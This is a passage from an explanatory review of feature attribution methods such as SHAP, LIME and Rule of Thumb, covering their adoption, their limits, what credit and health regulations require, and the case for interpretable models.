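SHAP is far ahead of LIME, although both are easy to use and leave the model unchanged. Speed on tree models is a likely reason. *φ-Table* (2025) credits efficient tree algorithms with making SHAP especially influential for tabular data, and Pratama and Tseng note that ensembles of trees lead the benchmarks in credit scoring. For these models, TreeSHAP gives exact Shapley values in a fraction of a second, while LIME gives an estimate that changes from run to run. SHAP's better-maintained software and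 wider range of plots probably helped too, but the download figures don't show how much each cause contributed.

TreeSHAP is fast, but it works only on models made entirely of trees. Pratama and Tseng's credit model combined four tree ensembles with two neural networks, so they used a slower sampling method and explained only 100 of the 6,517 applications in their test data.

### A format that people accept

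SHAP presents a prediction as a short sum that anyone can check. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare*, a guide for clinical researchers (Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues, 2026), gives the example of a patient whose risk is 15% when the average is 10%. Age adds 2 percentage points, blood pressure adds 4 and current medication subtracts 1, which together make up the 5-point difference.

According to the guide, many people consider SHAP the "gold standard" for explaining individual predictions. That reputation helps keep SHAP in use, because an author who reports SHAP scores doesn't have to defend an unfamiliar choice. In the study by Krishna and colleagues, practitioners who saw conflicting explanations also often chose between them based on the methods' reputations.

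Acceptance is weak evidence that the scores help anyone. *Explainable AI in Clinical Decision Support Systems* reports that 87% of the studies it reviewed claimed better interpretability, but only 11 studies used robust statistical tests to show that adding explanations had not reduced performance. Those tests did not measure whether clinicians made better decisions. According to the kidney disease review, using SHAP or LIME doesn't establish that an explanation is stable or clinically useful.

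Guides can also spread misunderstandings. Padmanabhan and colleagues sensibly warn readers not to treat SHAP scores as causes, but they write that SHAP assumes features contribute independently to predictions. Shapley values account for interactions between features, although the scores alone don't show them.

A list of signed numbers suits analysts better than customers. Pratama and Tseng point out that neither loan officers nor applicants read such lists, and that a growing number of researchers propose using language models to turn them into prose. They built a system that combined SHAP and LIME scores, passed the four highest-ranked factors to a small language model (2.7 billion parameters), and prompted it to write two or three plain sentences.

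In a case Pratama and Tseng checked, the text described three of the four factors as raising the applicant's risk when, according to the scores, they lowered it. They link this error to disagreement between SHAP and LIME and to unstable signs. But the prompt included the signs, so their instability doesn't explain why the text contradicted them. This is one case from a small, old model, and a current model might do better. Pratama and Tseng propose checking the finished text against the scores, which takes little work with any model.

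### What the rules require

Laws and regulators create a demand for reasons behind automated decisions, and attribution is a quick way to supply them, but none of the main rules on these decisions requires SHAP, LIME or any other attribution method.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on certain high-risk AI systems significantly affects them. The organisation that made the decision must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The explanation must be "clear and meaningful", but the article does not specify a technique. SHAP scores might supply part of the explanation, but they would not show how the organisation used the model's output.

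In the United States, Regulation B implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. It requires a lender that rejects an application to give the specific, principal reasons or tell the applicant how to obtain them. For credit scoring systems, the regulation's official commentary describes two acceptable methods for identifying those reasons and allows others that give substantially similar results.

One of the two methods compares the applicant's points for each factor with the average for all applicants. Suppose a scorecard gives an applicant 15 points for payment history, where the average is 50, and 30 for length of employment, where the average is 40. The shortfalls are 35 and 10, so payment history is the first reason. Because a scorecard adds up separate points for each factor, these shortfalls are also the applicant's SHAP scores, −35 and −10, if all applicants serve as background data.

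The other method uses the averages of applicants who only just passed, which is equivalent to giving SHAP different background data. So for scorecards, SHAP reproduces procedures that the commentary already accepts. A model with strong interactions has no separate points for each feature to compare, and the commentary does not settle whether SHAP's results would count as substantially similar.

*The Attribution Impossibility* argues that unstable feature rankings undermine notices that explain rejections, since retraining a model can change the main reason given. It also argues that lenders and other companies should disclose this instability under Article 13 of the AI Act, which covers "known and foreseeable" circumstances that may create risks.

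That is the paper's own interpretation of Article 13. The instability also doesn't make a notice false, because a lender has to explain the decision made by the model it actually used. The problem is more serious for an auditor assessing a lender's practice over several years, because the lender may retrain the model many times in that period.

Bank supervisors have been cautious about the methods. *Managing explanations*, a 2025 paper from the Financial Stability Institute, part of the Bank for International Settlements, describes SHAP and LIME as available techniques but endorses neither as a standard. It warns that the explanations such techniques produce can be inaccurate and unstable. It also discusses letting banks use models that are harder to explain if they perform better and the bank manages the risks.

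Health regulators have set similarly general requirements. A guide by Padmanabhan and colleagues describes two documents on transparency and credibility. American, Canadian and British regulators jointly issued principles for good machine-learning practice in 2021, and a 2025 draft from the US Food and Drug Administration sets out seven steps for assessing a model's credibility.

Vague requirements may favour familiar methods. Some industry experts in Dhaini and colleagues' study said they struggled to work out what the AI Act required. A company unsure what the law requires can at least point out that it uses the same method as its competitors, though this would not show that the explanations are correct.

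### What the alternatives cost

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have reversed the decision. For a rejected loan applicant, the change might be an income €5,000 higher. This is easier to act on than a SHAP score, which doesn't show what would happen if the feature changed. But a loan €2,000 smaller might also have worked, and someone has to choose which change to report. Finding such changes requires either access to the model's internals or many extra runs, and the results can include changes the applicant can't make.

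Direct queries are better for someone with a specific question about the model, but they don't help an analyst decide where to start.

Rawal and colleagues propose a method, Rule of Thumb, that needs no extra model runs. It fits a sum of one-feature functions to a model's recorded predictions for a whole dataset, randomly hiding some features during the fitting. A feature's score reflects how much knowing its value helps predict the model's output. After this one-time fit, each explanation takes almost no computation. Rawal and colleagues estimate that, for a language model with public weights, 13 million Rule of Thumb explanations take as long as one SHAP explanation.

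One study tested how well different methods' scores picked out the passages of court judgments that people had marked as important. On a scale where 1 is perfect, Rule of Thumb got 0.77, SHAP 0.74, Integrated Gradients 0.65 and LIME 0.62, while randomly assigned scores got 0.47. The test measures plausibility, meaning how well the scores match people's judgment, and the model may have relied on other passages.

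Rule of Thumb also measures something different from SHAP. Like conditional Shapley values, it can give a nonzero score to a feature that the model never uses if that feature is correlated with one the model does use. For one patient in a diabetes dataset, an age of 30 lowered the predicted risk according to Rule of Thumb but raised it according to SHAP. A user who switched from SHAP to save money would therefore also change what the scores mean.

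New methods appear constantly. *Position* (2026) used a language model to classify 617 papers on explainability from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. It found that 77% proposed a new method, while only 11% formally defined what an explanation should achieve. Without agreed goals, a practitioner has little basis for deciding that a new method is better than SHAP, so it is reasonable to keep using SHAP.

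### The case for interpretable models

The most radical alternative is to avoid opaque models. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued for this in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). She uses "interpretable" for models whose own structure shows how they reach a prediction, such as short lists of rules or scorecards.

Rudin argues that an explanation of an opaque model can't be completely faithful, because an explanation that matched the model everywhere would make the model unnecessary. If a simple explanation agrees with the model on 90% of cases, it is wrong about the other 10%, and a user doesn't know which ones. This applies most directly to surrogate models such as LIME's. SHAP scores always add up to the prediction, so they can't fail in this way, but many different models can produce the same scores. A person affected by a decision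 can't learn the rule behind it from either kind of explanation.

She also disputes that interpretability usually costs accuracy, at least for tables with meaningful columns. Her best-known example is a model that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. It predicts an arrest in three situations:

- The defendant is a man aged 18 to 20.
- The defendant is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences.
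- The defendant has more than three prior offences.

This model was about as accurate as the commercial tool COMPAS on data from a Florida county. A defendant's lawyer can read the whole model, check the facts and object to the use of sex or age, which no list of attributions for COMPAS would fully allow.

A readable model can also expose errors in what models have learned. Padmanabhan and colleagues cite a case in which models of pneumonia risk learned that patients with asthma were less likely to have complications. The pattern was real, but it arose because hospitals treated those patients more aggressively. Researchers noticed the problem because the pattern appeared as an explicit rule in a rule-based model trained on the same data. This gave them reason to distrust a more accurate neural network as well.

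Practitioners disagree with Rudin about how well interpretable models perform. Many of the experts in Dhaini and colleagues' study said that models designed to be interpretable often perform worse, and that this matters most in medicine and law, where users want both accuracy and explanations. Pratama and Tseng describe the advantage of tree ensembles over logistic regression in credit scoring as "material but not overwhelming" and write that lenders are unwilling to give it up.

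Their results suggest that accuracy scores can exaggerate what a lender would lose by using a simpler model. Their ensemble had a 95.4% chance of ranking a random defaulter as riskier than a random borrower who repaid, 1.4 percentage points higher than the best single model. At their decision threshold, it caught only six more of the 1,422 defaults than a random forest did, and the cost of errors was less than 2% lower. A random forest is also opaque, so this doesn't show that a scorecard would have done as well, but it does show that a lender should compare the cost of actual decisions before ruling out a readable model.

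Interpretable models don't solve every problem with attributions either. When two features are collinear, two equally accurate scorecards can give them very different weights. The Lasso is an extreme case because, as in the gene experiment, it tends to keep one feature of a collinear group and drop the others. A rejected applicant would still get the exact reasons for the decision, but a scientist could not conclude from the model that the dropped features were unimportant.

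The argument for using readable models instead is harder to apply to photographs and free text. A short rule about pixels would be useless, and nobody has built a readable model that matches a large language model. Some image networks compare parts of a picture with stored examples, which gives users more to check than a heatmap, but these networks take more work to build. Here, the realistic alternative to an attribution is often to test the model's behaviour directly or to have no explanation.

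### When a rough tool is good enough

The best defence of continued use is that an attribution can be useful even if it is often wrong, as long as someone checks it before acting on it. Two cases described earlier show that the outcome depends on how the check is done. Sundararajan and colleagues confirmed the design flaw in their molecule network by inspecting its architecture, so their conclusion didn't depend on the scores. The data scientist in Kaur and colleagues' study also ran a check, but used the same corrupted ages that the model had learned from, and wrongly concluded that all was good.

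The same standard applies to scientific hypotheses. A laboratory that uses SHAP to choose which of 1,000 genes to study first wastes an experiment if a score is wrong. But if a paper presents the ranking as a finding about the disease, readers may never learn that the model could have used a correlated gene instead. Rawal and colleagues warn that SHAP and LIME can suggest wrong hypotheses in this way. However, their demonstration favours their own method, Rule of Thumb, because both treat a feature as important if it helps to predict the model's output.

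People affected by high-stakes decisions often can't check the explanations they receive. A rejected borrower can't retrain the lender's model, and a patient can't inspect the network that analyzed the scan. Rudin's argument for using interpretable models in such decisions is strongest when the data is a table and an interpretable model performs about as well. If no such model exists, the lender or hospital can still test an explanation, for example by changing the feature named as the main reason and checking whether the prediction changes as the explanation implies.
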